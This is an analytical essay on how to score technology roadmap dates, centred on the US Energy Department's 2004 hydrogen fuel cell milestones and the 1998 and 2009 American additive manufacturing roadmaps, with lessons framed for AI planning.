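# How accurate technology roadmaps have been, why their dates are missed, and what this means for planning AI development

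## What a technology roadmap is and how to score its dates

A technology roadmap is a published plan that sets out technical milestones and the research needed to reach them. A milestone is a stated result with a date attached, such as a cost, a performance level or a working demonstration. Government agencies and industry associations write roadmaps to coordinate research, persuade funders and tell suppliers what a field will need and when. Companies draw up similar plans for their own products but rarely release them. Many public roadmaps date from the 1990s and 2000s, so their milestones have fallen due, and anyone with the original document can check them against what happened. People who plan for artificial intelligence also rely on dated milestones, and the record of older roadmaps gives some indication of how far to trust such dates.

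### Layers, time and a short history

The standard technology roadmap is a chart with time running from left to right and several stacked layers. Markets sit at the top, products below them, and technologies below those. Some roadmaps add layers for research, skills and money. In *Roadmapping Field Study Update 2023* (Schimpf, Phaal and colleagues, 2023), the market layer covers why anyone should act, the product layer what to build, the technology layer how to build it, and the time axis when.

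The links between the layers matter most, because they turn a goal in one layer into targets for the next. The US Energy Department, for instance, wanted hydrogen cars on sale by 2020. According to *Hydrogen Fuel Initiative* (2008), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, the department concluded that fuel cells therefore had to be ready by 2015. It based its research targets on that deadline, including one to cut the platinum in a fuel cell by more than 80 percent from 2005 levels or find a substitute.

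The practice came out of American aerospace. *Technology roadmapping* (Kerr and Phaal, 2020) reports an example from 1963, found in a search of technical archives. *Nuclear Rockets Based on Graphite Reactor Technology* (Finger, Johnson and colleagues, 1964) described this chart as "a coarse roadmap of space missions". The chart is a grid of nine boxes, with Earth orbit, the Moon and the planets across the top, and uncrewed flights, early crewed flights and routine crewed operations down the side. It has no dates, but the accompanying text put a lunar base in the second half of the 1970s and crewed flights to Mars or Venus some time after 1980.

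Boeing drew a similar chart in 1967 for the instruments on a planned series of Mars missions. In 1976 Lockheed drew one for civilian drones under a NASA contract. It had separate bands for users, aircraft systems and research, and gave 1980–85 as the time frame for the drones' use. In 1977 Lawrence Livermore Laboratory charted routes to commercial fusion power from 1980 to 2008, overlaying a cautious, an aggressive and an accelerated plan on the same page.

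Management scholars largely overlooked this early work. A 1987 article by Willyard and McClees made the method popular. They worked at Motorola, an electronics company that had been drawing roadmaps since the 1970s. Their example, which researchers at the University of Cambridge (2020) reproduce, is a ten-year roadmap for car radios. In 1997 the Dutch firm Philips and EIRMA, a European association of industrial research managers, published the accounts that spread the market–product–technology layout.

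By then whole industries were sharing roadmaps. The most famous was the American chipmakers' roadmap, which grew out of a government-sponsored workshop in 1991. Their trade association took it over the following year. In *Introduction to technology roadmapping*, Garcia writes that such a roadmap must contain performance targets common to the industry, the alternatives and milestones for meeting them, and a shared path for research. Governments sponsored roadmaps for many other industries too. Canada's industry department co-sponsored 40 between 1995 and 2011, and more than 2,700 companies took part.

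A roadmap is looser than a project plan. *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia and Bray, 1997), a guide from Sandia National Laboratories, treats a roadmap as a high-level strategy that may show several routes to the same performance target. Scheduling the actual projects comes afterwards, as ordinary project management. EIRMA's guide described a roadmap as "a living document" that changes with circumstances. Revising a roadmap this way is sensible for planning, but it makes the dates harder to check later.

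### Target, forecast or commitment

A date on a roadmap can be a target, a forecast or a commitment. In an invented example, a national water agency publishes a roadmap in 2004 with this milestone: by 2012, a desalination plant will make fresh water from seawater using 2 kilowatt-hours of electricity per cubic metre.

The agency may just want that result, in which case the line is a target. McConnell, in *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, defines a target as a statement of a desirable business objective, and notes that even a mandatory objective may be unachievable. If no plant achieves the result until 2024, the agency hasn't made a wrong prediction. The fair test is whether the target was worth setting and whether it changed anything. For example, engineers may have built better membranes because of it, and the field might otherwise have taken until 2035.

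If the agency's engineers instead expect the result and put its chance at 60 percent, the line is a forecast. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter in an OTexts textbook, defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible from everything known at the time, and says businesses often confuse it with setting goals. One failed forecast at 60 percent doesn't show that the engineers forecast badly, because about four in ten such forecasts should fail. Judging the engineers requires collecting all their 60 percent forecasts and checking whether about 60 percent came true.

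A builder who signs a contract to deliver the plant by 2012 has made a commitment, and delivering it in 2024 breaches that commitment, regardless of what anyone expected in 2004. McConnell notes that a commitment can be bolder or more cautious than the estimate behind it. A prudent builder who saw a 60 percent chance of finishing by 2012 would probably have promised 2015.

Roadmap authors seldom say which of these they mean, but the direction in which they worked gives a hint. As Kerr and Phaal summarise it, EIRMA's guide distinguishes between working backwards from a result chosen in advance and working forwards from what a technology can do. Working backwards produces targets, while working forwards produces something nearer to a forecast. The hydrogen date of 2020 is almost purely a target. The aim was that a child born in 2003 could have a hydrogen vehicle as a first car, so the year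 was worked out from the age at which people start driving.

Motives also blur the line between forecasts and targets. OTexts' *Key principles* warns that managers who use forecasts as targets may set them low to make them easy to beat. People who run a public research programme are probably tempted to set optimistic ones instead, because the roadmap also helps them raise money. Bob Galvin, who ran Motorola, praised roadmaps partly because they "attract resources from business and government".

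Scoring a roadmap's targets as forecasts is useful because readers treat them that way, though it is a little unfair. A carmaker or ministry that plans around a 2015 target needs to know how often such dates are met, whatever the authors intended. The score measures how reliable the dates are, and is only weak evidence of how well the authors could predict.

### Hit rate and slip ratio

Scoring starts with the exact wording of the milestone in the original edition, because later summaries tend to tidy it up. Before looking at outcomes, the scorer must decide what would count as meeting it. The desalination milestone does not specify whether a pilot rig counts or only a commercial plant, whether the 2 kilowatt-hours include the pumps that bring the seawater in, or whether the plant must hold that figure for a year or just an afternoon. The scorer then searches later primary sources for the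 year in which somebody first met the chosen criteria.

Two numbers come out of this. The hit rate is the share of milestones met by their dates. The slip ratio is the time a milestone took divided by the time the roadmap allowed:

slip ratio = (year met − year published) ÷ (year due − year published)

The slip ratio is the time a milestone took divided by its forecast horizon, both counted from the year the milestone was set. The desalination milestone, set in 2004 for 2012, had a horizon of 8 years. The field reached it in 2024, after 20 years, so the slip ratio is 20/8 = 2.5. A ratio of 1 means the milestone was met on time, and a ratio below 1 means it was met early.

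Both numbers are necessary because the hit rate treats a milestone that arrives one year late the same as one that arrives thirty years late. The slip ratio also measures lateness relative to the length of the forecast, so a three-year delay gives 1.15 on a twenty-year horizon but 2.5 on a two-year horizon. The ratio can't fall below 0 but has no upper limit, so the median is a safer summary than the average, which a single very late milestone can raise a lot.

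If a milestone is still unmet, we can calculate only a minimum for its slip ratio, which rises each year. For example, a 1964 forecast put a lunar base in the second half of the 1970s. The latest date in that range, the end of 1979, gives a horizon of 15 years. By 2026, 62 years had passed without a base, so the slip ratio was already above 62/15, or about 4.1.

It is tempting to leave such cases out, on the grounds that there is no date to enter. Suppose the water agency's roadmap of 2004 had five milestones and someone scored them in 2026:

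| Milestone | Due | Met | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2008 | 2008 | 1.0 |
| B | 2010 | 2009 | 0.83 |
| C | 2012 | 2024 | 2.5 |
| D | 2012 | not by 2026 | above 2.75 |
| E | 2014 | not by 2026 | above 2.2 |

The hit rate is two out of five, or 40 percent. Without D and E, it rises to two out of three, or 67 percent, and the median slip ratio is 1.0, which makes the roadmap look on time. With D and E included, the median is the third-lowest of five values and must lie between 2.2 (the floor for E) and 2.5 (the value for C), so the typical milestone took more than twice as long as planned. The mean can't be calculated unless D and E are both met, but it must be above 1.85. Excluding unmet milestones makes the record look better than it is because those are the slow ones.

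The opposite mistake is to count a milestone for 2035 if it has already been met but leave it out if it hasn't, which inflates the hit rate. The hit rate should include only milestones whose dates have passed.

### Obstacles to scoring

Luke Muehlhauser, in a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to find out how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead have been, but learned little. The few large retrospective studies he found had serious faults, and the follow-up he commissioned was also hard to learn from. Most of his write-up is a list of seven reasons for this difficulty, which apply to roadmaps to varying degrees.

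The first difficulty in scoring dates is vague wording. A 1964 forecast predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but gave no accuracy figure to define "reliable". By contrast, a 1975 forecast that a relay satellite system would handle data at gigabit rates by 2000 can be checked. Roadmaps are less vague than most old forecasts because many of their milestones are numbers with units, but some of their dates are still impossible to score. NASA dated crewed flights to Mars or Venus "probably post-1980", which could not be proved wrong however late the flights came.

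Even a precisely worded forecast can't be scored if nobody collected the figure. Forecasters in 1980 expected 400 cities to have more than a million inhabitants by 2000. The commissioned study found two sources, but neither had a count for 2000. Roadmap milestones about cost have the same problem when manufacturers keep their costs private.

Even fewer roadmaps state probabilities. Without them, a reader can compute a roadmap's hit rate and still be unable to tell whether its authors were overconfident. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time was overconfident if they gave each one a 90 percent chance, but not if they gave each one 50 percent. Lucent, a telecommunications equipment maker, included market, technical and schedule risks on its roadmaps and gave a probability for each, but Kerr and Phaal say this practice is still rare.

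A hit rate also doesn't measure how hard the milestones were. An agency could get a perfect record by listing only things that were going to happen anyway. The natural check is to compare the roadmap with a naive baseline, such as the number of milestones that a straight-line extension of the past trend would have got right, but Muehlhauser found that such baselines were often unavailable. Forecasters have also had little reason to worry about their scores because, as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them.

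The remaining two reasons limit what we can learn from a score. Without a randomised trial or a similarly strong design, we can't tell why one method has a better record than another. And a record in one kind of forecasting may not carry over to another. Muehlhauser thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on expert political judgement came closest to sound evidence, but the "long-term" results Tetlock published in 2005 mostly cover three to five years, much less than many roadmaps cover.

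Using a slip ratio means reading a forecast as a claim that an event will first occur in roughly a given year. That is reasonable for a milestone such as the desalination plant, where sooner is better. It makes no sense for a forecast of the US population in 2000, because passing the figure in 1990 would be an error rather than an early success. The commissioned study read every forecast this way and reached some odd verdicts as a result.

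Roadmaps are revised over time, so their authors can move a date before it arrives, and then nobody records a miss. By January 2008 the US Energy Department had moved its date for producing hydrogen with wind power from 2015 to 2017. GAO attributed such changes to technical difficulty and tight budgets, which are good reasons to revise a plan. Scoring each edition against its own dates would still record the miss, so success in 2017 would count as a hit for the later edition and a miss for the earlier one.

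Dates are harder to score when laboratory results are treated as products. A review from the National Academies Press put the projected cost of a fuel cell system for cars at about four times the 2015 target of $30 per kilowatt, assuming relatively proven technology. With newer, unproven technology, the projection fell to about $67 per kilowatt, roughly twice the target. How close the programme was to its goal therefore depends on whether unproven technology counts. GAO's figure of about $8,000 for a system is a cost "at high volume", which means it is an engineering estimate of what each unit would cost in mass production, not a price any buyer had paid.

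Measured accuracy also depends on which roadmaps are examined. Phaal (2011), in *Public-Domain Roadmaps*, listed more than 2,000. Some are roadmaps only in a loose sense, such as a community college degree plan, but a sample of a dozen would still be well under 1 percent of the list. Famous roadmaps attract attention because they were conspicuously right or wrong. Muehlhauser had the same complaint about arguments over forecasting, in which each side cites its favourite anecdotes. Company roadmaps are mostly absent from the public record because firms keep them confidential. When Schimpf and colleagues surveyed organisations in 2015, they found that most used roadmaps for horizons of up to five years. The roadmaps outsiders can score therefore tend to be long-range and publicly sponsored, and their dates probably slip more than those in a firm's plan for its next product.

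## Hydrogen fuel cells: the US Energy Department's targets for 2010 and 2015

The US Energy Department's hydrogen programme is a good first case because the department set numerical targets with deadlines and had to report its progress to Congress. The department wanted to replace petrol engines in cars with fuel cells, which combine hydrogen with oxygen to make electricity and emit only water and heat. That required a cheap fuel cell that lasted as long as an engine, a tank that held enough hydrogen for a long drive, and hydrogen that cost no more than petrol.

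### The plans of 2002 to 2005

The U.S. Department of Energy's *National Hydrogen Energy Roadmap* (2002) came out of a two-day workshop with about 220 technical experts and industry practitioners. Seven people, including employees of Ford, ChevronTexaco and Princeton University, guided the drafting. They hoped the roadmap would inspire companies and public agencies to coordinate their work, and described it as "neither a government research and development plan nor an industrial commercialization plan".

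Politicians set the 2015 deadline. In January 2003 President Bush announced $1.2 billion for hydrogen research. Days later his Energy Secretary, Spencer Abraham, said government coordination would move industry's decision on whether to sell hydrogen cars from 2030 up to 2015. Department staff then drew up a chart of milestones leading to that decision. The chart is in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Hydrogen Posture Plan* (2004), whose cover is labeled "Pre-Decisional Draft".

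The chart's cost targets for the fuel cell itself are $45 per kilowatt by 2010 and $30 by 2015. Fuel cells in cars were to last 2,000 hours by 2009 and 5,000 hours by 2013, when the cars were also to have a 300-mile range. The department equates 5,000 hours with about 150,000 miles of driving. Hydrogen made from natural gas at the filling station had to cost $2.50 a kilogram by 2009 and $1.50 by 2010, before tax. A kilogram of hydrogen holds about as much energy as a gallon of petrol, so these figures can be read as prices per gallon.

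The storage milestones for 2010 required hydrogen to make up 6 percent of the storage system's weight, and the system to hold 1,500 watt-hours per litre and cost $4 per kilowatt-hour stored. The 2015 milestones were 9 percent, 2,700 watt-hours per litre and $2 per kilowatt-hour. The chart ends in 2015 with the commercialisation decision, which industry would base on whether the technology satisfied customers and made business sense.

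Most of the costs in the department's 2004 plan are projections of what the technology would cost if produced in high volume, as is GAO's figure of $8,000 for a fuel cell system. The department could therefore meet its $1.50 milestone for hydrogen even if nobody was selling hydrogen at close to that price.

The third document, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Multi-Year Research, Development, and Demonstration Plan*, contains the detailed targets and schedules for the office that did most of the work. The draft dates from June 2003 and the first edition from January 2005, according to the revision history in the 2012 edition.

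The department treated its dates as something between targets and forecasts. It warned that the research might fail, and said this was why a decision would come before the market phase. But it also wrote that the President's funding would put the programme on track for the 2015 milestones. *DOE Releases Long-Term Hydrogen Plan* (Shepard, 2004) quoted Abraham as saying that the timelines provided "clear and scientific measures to track and demonstrate progress", so it seems fair to measure the programme's progress against them.

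### Numbers taken from the petrol engine

*Hydrogen Program Goal-Setting Methodologies*, published by the U.S. Department of Energy in August 2006, answered a request from Congress to explain how the department set its goals. The department based its top-level goals on what a hydrogen car would have to compete with. Hydrogen had to cost the same per mile as petrol at the prices in official government projections, and the fuel cell had to cost about as much as an engine and gearbox.

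The paper's goal for a conventional engine is also $30 per kilowatt. For an 80-kilowatt fuel cell, that comes to $2,400, near the middle of the $2,000 to $3,000 that GAO gave as the cost of producing a conventional engine.

The same table of goals gives cost targets of $45 per kilowatt by 2010 and $30 by 2015 for engines that burn hydrogen instead of petrol, the same as for fuel cells. The two technologies have little in common, so there is no obvious reason for their costs to fall at the same rate. The matching targets are therefore easier to explain as the price either technology would have to beat to compete than as estimates of progress.

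Other goals also reflected American habits. Officials noted that buyers in Europe and Asia might accept more expensive hydrogen because their petrol cost more, and a range below 300 miles because they drove shorter distances.

The department chose the first goals together with Chrysler, Ford and General Motors. Five energy companies accepted them when they joined the partnership, after President Bush launched his hydrogen initiative in early 2003. Outsiders contributed through workshops, public comment and reviews by the National Academies. The 2006 paper describes this consultation at length but does not estimate how fast costs were likely to fall.

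Years later the department told Congress that its timeline reflected a pace that experts in industry, universities and national laboratories considered technically feasible. They may well have thought so, but the 2015 date was already in Abraham's budget statement of February 2003, a year before the milestone chart appeared, so they were probably judging a date that someone else had picked.

The process worked well at one early milestone. Some researchers wanted to make hydrogen inside the car from petrol or natural gas, so that drivers wouldn't need hydrogen filling stations. The 2004 plan scheduled a decision on this research for that year and required 78 percent efficiency and a start-up time under half a minute. An independent panel reviewed the data and concluded that the technology would take too long and use too much energy to start. The department stopped the research that year, and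 its industrial partners dropped the goal too.

### Targets and results

The table compares the 2004 milestones with the best results the department had reported by April 2012. Most of the results come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Hydrogen and Fuel Cell Activities, Progress, and Plans* (2013), a report to Congress on the period up to August 2010. The more recent ones come from the department's fact sheet *Progress and Accomplishments in Hydrogen and Fuel Cells*.

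| Milestone in the 2004 plan | Due | Best reported result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to keep working on making hydrogen inside the car | 2004 | Stopped in 2004 | Met |
| 2,000 hours of use in cars | 2009 | More than 2,500 hours by 2010 | Met |
| Hydrogen from natural gas at a projected $2.50/kg | 2009 | About $3 | Missed |
| Hydrogen from natural gas at a projected $1.50/kg | 2010 | About $3 | Missed |
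| Fuel cell at $45/kW in mass production | 2010 | $51 in 2010, $49 in 2011 | Narrowly missed |
| Storage at 6% by weight, 1,500 Wh/litre and $4/kWh | 2010 | 5.4% and about 1,030 Wh/litre | Missed |
| 5,000 hours and 300 miles in cars | 2013 | 2,500 hours; 430 miles in one car | Not yet due |
| Fuel cell at $30/kW | 2015 | $49 in 2011 | Not yet due |

Six of these milestones were due by 2010, and the department met two of them, a hit rate of 33 percent. This count covers the parts that matter most to a car buyer and leaves out the chart's milestones for coal plants, safety codes and stationary generators. The $2.50 hydrogen milestone was set five years ahead and was still unmet after eight, a slip ratio above 1.6. The ratio for the $1.50 milestone was above 1.3 and rising.

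Of the results, the fuel cell's cost was the closest to its target. The department's estimate fell from $275 per kilowatt in 2002 to $73 in 2008, $61 in 2009, $51 in 2010 and $49 in 2011. The 2009 estimate assumes production of 500,000 units a year. The report to Congress gives the $275 in 2002 dollars and the $61 in 2009 dollars, so the fall was somewhat steeper after adjusting for inflation.

The number of targets met also depends on inflation, because the 2006 table of goals is in 2001 dollars. American consumer prices rose by a little over 20 percent from 2001 to 2010, so the 2010 target of $45 is about $55 in 2010 dollars. If the $51 estimate is in 2010 dollars, the fuel cell met that target and the hit rate rises to three out of six. The 2015 target of $30 becomes about $38 in 2011 dollars, still well below $49. Adjusting for inflation also narrows the gap for the $2.50 hydrogen milestone,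 but the $1.50 milestone was still missed.

The department's report to Congress said that it was on track to reach $30 by 2015, and past progress gave some grounds for this. From 2002 to 2011 the estimate fell by an average of about 17 percent a year, and at that rate it would have reached $30 during 2014. But it fell only 4 percent from 2010 to 2011, and at that rate it would have reached $30 in about 2023. One year is weak evidence of a slowdown, especially since the $51 figure was preliminary. Still, the forecast depended heavily on which years the forecaster extrapolated from.

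### The demonstration cars

Projections for a hypothetical factory are little help in judging how a car performs on the road, so the department also paid part of the cost of a road test called the Learning Demonstration. It invited proposals in 2003 and selected four teams, each with a carmaker and an energy company. By April 2012 the teams had run more than 180 fuel cell cars and 25 filling stations, and the cars had covered 3.6 million miles in more than 500,000 trips. The table shows how the cars were performing in 2010.

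| Measure | Target | Result by 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Durability | 2,000 hours by 2009 | 2,500 hours |
| Range | 250 miles by 2009 | Up to 254 miles |
| Fuel cell efficiency | 60% by 2009 | 53–59% |
| Refuelling rate | 1.0 kg a minute by 2007 | 0.77 kg a minute |
| Hydrogen cost per gallon equivalent | $3 by 2009 | $7.70–$10.30 |

The teams met two of the five targets and came very close on efficiency. Both successes depend on counting the best results. The range is "up to" 254 miles, and according to the department's report, only "some" vehicles reached 2,500 hours. The report also lists the 2,500 hours as a "projected durability", which suggests that engineers extrapolated part of it from the wear they had measured. The milestones don't specify whether the typical car had to reach the target. If it did, the teams probably missed the range milestone.

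Even so, the durability result was an advance on the best figure from 2006, which was 950 hours. But it was much lower than the laboratory results, where the central component of the fuel cell had lasted more than 7,000 hours in tests that imitated driving. A reader who saw only the laboratory figure would have thought the 5,000-hour target had already been exceeded.

Hydrogen cost was by far the worst miss, and the reason was scale. Independent panels had estimated that hydrogen from natural gas would cost $2.75 to $3.50 a kilogram, and the department relied on such estimates when it reported a cost of $3. The panels assumed that each station would make 1,500 kilograms a day and that builders would put up 500 stations a year. The demonstration had 25 stations. Together they produced or dispensed about 152,000 kilograms over the life of the project, which one station of the assumed size would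 make in about 100 days.

Hydrogen from electrolysis, which splits water with electricity, showed the same gap. The panels estimated $4.90 to $5.70 a kilogram, while the estimate from the demonstration was $10.00 to $12.90. Both are projections, but the demonstration's is based on stations that had been built and run.

### Cars sold and stations built

In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress set its own goals of at least 100,000 hydrogen vehicles in the United States by 2010 and 2.5 million by 2020. Between 2003 and the summer of 2010, companies put a little over 300 hydrogen vehicles on American roads, about 0.3 percent of the 2010 goal, and installed more than 60 filling stations.

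The department never accepted that goal. It told Congress that its own timeline "was not intended to meet" the goal, and that fuel cells were still too expensive and wore out too soon. It thought it was too early to say whether industry could reach 2.5 million by 2020. But it cited studies in which Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the National Academies judged a similar scale realistic within 10 to 15 years, given enough government support.

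Carmakers expected far fewer cars. Honda planned to lease about 200 over three years in Japan and the United States combined. An estimate based on carmakers' answers to the California Fuel Cell Partnership put 4,200 cars on the road in 2013–2015 and 54,300 in 2016–2018. If Congress had asked the carmakers, it would have learned that even their hopeful plans would not meet the 2010 goal by 2018.

Toyota began selling a fuel cell car, the Mirai, in California in 2015, but in 2020 there were still only thousands of hydrogen cars on American roads. In 2005 Congress had set a goal of 100,000 within five years. The goal was still unmet after fifteen years, so its slip ratio was above 3.

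The projected cost of $49 per kilowatt was of little help to a carmaker because it assumed production of 500,000 fuel cells a year. No factory was making that many, and none would until there was demand for as many cars. Buyers needed somewhere to fill up, but fuel companies had little reason to build stations for a few hundred cars. Department officials knew about this problem from the start, and the 2002 roadmap calls it a "chicken and egg" dilemma. Yet the cost milestones assumed a production volume that could be reached only after the problem was solved.

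### How the targets moved

The department revised the Multi-Year Plan in 2007, 2009 and 2012. It also updated its overall plan in the *Hydrogen Posture Plan* (2006) and again in 2011. Several of the 2004 milestones changed in these revisions.

The department lowered its 2010 storage target from 6 percent hydrogen by weight to 4.5 percent. It then reported to Congress that a tank it had developed for cold, pressurized hydrogen exceeded the 2010 target. The tank reached 5.4 percent, which is above the lowered target but below the original one. It held about 31 grams of hydrogen per litre, or roughly 1,030 watt-hours, a third less than the 2004 plan required. Its cost also remained a problem.

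The hydrogen cost target rose, and its date moved back. The 2006 paper has a target of $2 to $3 by 2015, instead of $2.50 by 2009 and $1.50 by 2010. The department then reported that its projected cost of $3 had met the 2015 target. Under the 2004 plan, $3 was late and twice the target cost. There was a decent reason for the change, since the target was supposed to follow the price of petrol, and hydrogen can cost more and still compete if petrol becomes more expensive. According to GAO, oil cost American refiners about $41 a barrel in 2004 and about $80 by October 2007. But the change also means that a rise in the oil price, which had nothing to do with hydrogen research, helped the programme meet its target.

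The 2004 plan set a target for cars to last 5,000 hours by 2013. By 2010 the department expected to reach that in the laboratory by 2015 and on the road by 2017, thirteen years after the plan instead of nine. The target for hydrogen from wind may have slipped twice. The 2004 plan aimed for $2.85 a kilogram by 2010, and in 2008 GAO recorded a delay from 2015 to 2017, though the two targets may not be identical.

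In the preface to the 2012 edition, the department announced that it was "reducing emphasis" on a single readiness milestone for cars. It now expected different uses of fuel cells to become ready at different times. In a report dated August 2013, a year after that announcement, the department told Congress that it was on track for 2015. The report covered a period that had ended three years earlier, so the assurance was already out of date.

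In January 2008, GAO noted that the department had pushed back several interim dates without revising its overall view of what it could achieve by 2015. GAO recommended that the department publish a new assessment, and the department agreed to do so that year. The next overall plan in the department's list of past roadmaps is from September 2011.

### The case for the programme

The programme's defenders have good evidence of technical progress. The estimated cost of fuel cells fell by more than 80 percent in nine years, and their durability on the road more than doubled in four. *The Department of Energy Hydrogen and Fuel Cells Program Plan* (2011) opens with praise from outside reviewers. In 2008, a National Academies committee found "very impressive technical progress" and judged that fuel cell cars were much closer to reality than in 2004. In 2010, another committee described the research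 as long-term and risky, with a high payoff, and thought that much of it wouldn't happen without government support.

Defenders can also say that the targets were meant to stretch researchers, since a programme that meets every target has probably aimed too low. Industry representatives told GAO that these dates were very ambitious given the technical difficulties and the budget. Nearly 25 percent of the initiative's money for 2004 to 2006 went to projects Congress had picked, largely outside the programme's research scope. The department's total funding for hydrogen and fuel cells later fell from $267 million in 2008 to $227 million in 2010.

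The results support this defence well for the fuel cell itself. The stretch target of $45, down from $275, made clear to engineers how far they had to go, and led them to cut the cost to $51. The target also stayed fixed until at least the 2010 deadline, so everyone could see how large the remaining gap was.

The defence that these were stretch targets is weaker for storage and hydrogen cost. Researchers missed the original figures by a wide margin, and the department then measured progress against easier ones. A stretch target is useful only if people still compare the result with it. A target meant to motivate researchers is also a poor basis for anyone else's plans. A fuel company that had built stations in time for a wave of cars in 2015 would have lost money.

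### Forklifts came first

Fuel cells did find buyers in these years, in markets that the 2004 milestone chart barely covers. A Battelle Memorial Institute study for the department had identified forklifts and backup power for telephone networks and emergency services as promising early uses. A warehouse needs only one hydrogen supply for all its forklifts, so it doesn't depend on public filling stations.

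The 2009 economic stimulus helped these markets grow. The department spent about $42 million of stimulus money and companies added about $54 million to install more than 1,000 fuel cells, mostly in forklifts and as backup power. FedEx, Coca-Cola and Sprint were among the companies that took part. By April 2012, according to the department's fact sheet, industry had ordered more than 3,500 additional forklifts and more than 1,300 additional backup systems without any department funding. The car programme did not yet have comparable commercial sales.

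The department might have got fuel cells to market sooner if it had spent more on stationary and portable uses. Industry representatives complained to GAO in 2007 that its focus on cars left little money for these uses, which they thought could reach the market before cars did. The department had cut their funding when budgets were tight, to protect the car programme and its 2015 date, but increased it again shortly before GAO published its review. By 2010 the department was aiming for early markets such as forklifts and backup power in 2010–2012, and for passenger cars last, in 2015–2020.

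## Additive manufacturing: the roadmaps of 1998 and 2009

Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, builds an object from a computer model by adding material, usually in thin layers. Some machines squeeze melted plastic through a nozzle. Others run a laser over a bed of metal or plastic powder and fuse the grains where the part should be. A printer needs no mould, so a factory can make one complicated part without first buying equipment just for that part. But printing is slow, and the machines and materials are expensive, so the cost per part hardly falls when the factory needs ten thousand.

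3D Systems released the first modern additive manufacturing machine in 1987, and carmakers used the early machines for prototypes. *Perspectives on Additive Manufacturing* (Bourell, 2016) reports that printing a model took a day or two, while a model shop with a backlog took one to two months. The industry called itself "rapid prototyping" for years, and it was unclear how far it could move from making models to making finished products.

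Two American roadmaps were attempts to answer that question. They are much harder to score than the hydrogen plans, although additive manufacturing has far more buyers than hydrogen cars do.

### The 1998 roadmap

The National Center for Manufacturing Sciences, an American research consortium, led the 1998 roadmap, *The Road to Manufacturing*. Most of the details below about how it was made come from *Roadmaps for Additive Manufacturing*, a talk by Bourell at the US standards institute NIST. Eight of the 11 participants came from industry and three from government or non-profit bodies. None came from universities, though one academic sat on the external review committee. The group updated a 1994 roadmap by the Energy Department's laboratories and added the industry's perspective. The consortium wanted the roadmap to guide a research programme on rapid prototyping that it was about to start.

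Anyone drawing up an additive manufacturing roadmap in 1998 had to choose between conflicting accounts of the industry. In August, *Rapid Cost Cuts RP sales up as prices plummet* (Murphy, 1998) put the industry's size at $452 million and described its future as bright. But MoldMaking Technology, a trade magazine, reported that revenue had fallen that year more sharply than ever before, after growing 35 to 50 percent a year for most of the 1990s. The article attributed the fall to a normal lull after the first enthusiasts had bought their machines.

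Bourell summarized the roadmap's main prediction as "trifurcation" and then "bifurcation", which apparently means that the market would split into three groups and later settle into two. He didn't name the groups in his summary. By the time of his talk, the market had clearly divided into cheap printers for hobbyists and expensive industrial machines. If the 1998 group had that division in mind, its prediction was a good one.

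In a table comparing the two roadmaps, Bourell rated the 1998 one "Mostly Correct". He rated it as a whole and didn't list which forecasts had come true, or how late, so we can't calculate a hit rate or a slip ratio from his rating. This way of scoring is so lenient that even the 2004 hydrogen plan could pass as mostly correct, despite its missed milestones.

Bourell was also judging the roadmaps as an insider. The agenda in NIST's *Roadmapping Workshop* (2012) dates his talk to 4 December 2012 and lists him as co-chair of the second roadmap. Kevin Jurrens, who presented the workshop's scope and objectives that morning, had contributed to both roadmaps, according to his NIST biography. People this involved in a field know it well, but they have reasons to remember its plans favorably.

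Evidence from the years in between suggests that the industry moved slowly in the direction of the roadmap's title. In *Rapid Manufacturing*, Terry Wohlers, a consultant whose annual reports are the industry's usual source of statistics, found in 2001 that some firms were beginning to print finished parts, mostly in small quantities. An expert panel that included Bourell reviewed European research in December 2004. Its report, *Additive/Subtractive Manufacturing Research and Development in Europe* (Beaman, Atwood and colleagues, 2007), describes a technology still used largely for prototypes and only starting to evolve towards manufacturing. The panel put any radical restructuring of manufacturing "several years hence".

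Wohlers later called the 1998 roadmap a useful guide, in Wohlers Associates' *Additive Manufacturing Roadmap*, but thought the work leading up to it was worth more. That may be right, but checking the roadmap's dates can't test it, because it is a claim about coordination.

### A roadmap that was mostly a research agenda

The second roadmap came out of a two-day workshop at the National Science Foundation in March 2009. Bourell organised the workshop with Ming Leu and David Rosen, who were also university engineers, and the foundation and the Office of Naval Research paid for it. The mix of participants was very different from 1998. Of the 65 people who attended, 29 came from universities, 21 from industry and 15 from government or non-profit bodies.

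*Editorial* (Campbell, 2009) describes how the participants worked. They could send in two-page papers beforehand on what the future might hold. After four opening talks, they split into groups to identify barriers, milestones and trends for topics such as design, materials and biotechnology. They asked where the technology "will/should" be in ten to 15 years and how research could speed it up, so their answers could be forecasts or targets.

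The resulting 92-page report made 26 recommendations. According to its preface, it is arguably "more a research agenda than a Roadmap, per se". Bourell hoped that funding bodies would use it as a guide, which helps to explain its form. A funder deciding what to pay for can act on "develop better control systems" without being told how good the systems must be or when they must be ready.

The workshop was planned to cover some numbers, as Grantome, a database of research grants, lists "affordability milestones" among the questions in its summary of the foundation's award. But the six recommendations that Wohlers Associates picks out contain no price, performance level or year. The only date is the roadmap's overall horizon, which Wohlers Associates gives as 10 to 12 years, or 2019 to 2021.

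Bourell's verdict on this roadmap in 2012 was "Too Early to Tell", which was reasonable less than four years in. Enough time has passed now, but the roadmap gives no numbers or individual dates, so we can check only whether each recommendation had its intended result.

### What became of six recommendations

Standards are the clearest success, but the workshop had little to do with them. ASTM International, which writes technical standards for industry, had already formed a committee on additive manufacturing. The committee first met in January 2009, about eleven weeks before the workshop, and the 59 attendees chose the name "additive manufacturing". The roadmap then recommended developing and adopting international standards like those the committee had begun. By 2016 ASTM and the International Organization for Standardization had a joint standard that defined the field's terms and sorted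 its processes into seven categories. ASTM was still working on standards and certification in 2025. The recommendation set no target number of standards, so it could be judged as met after the first one or as impossible to complete.

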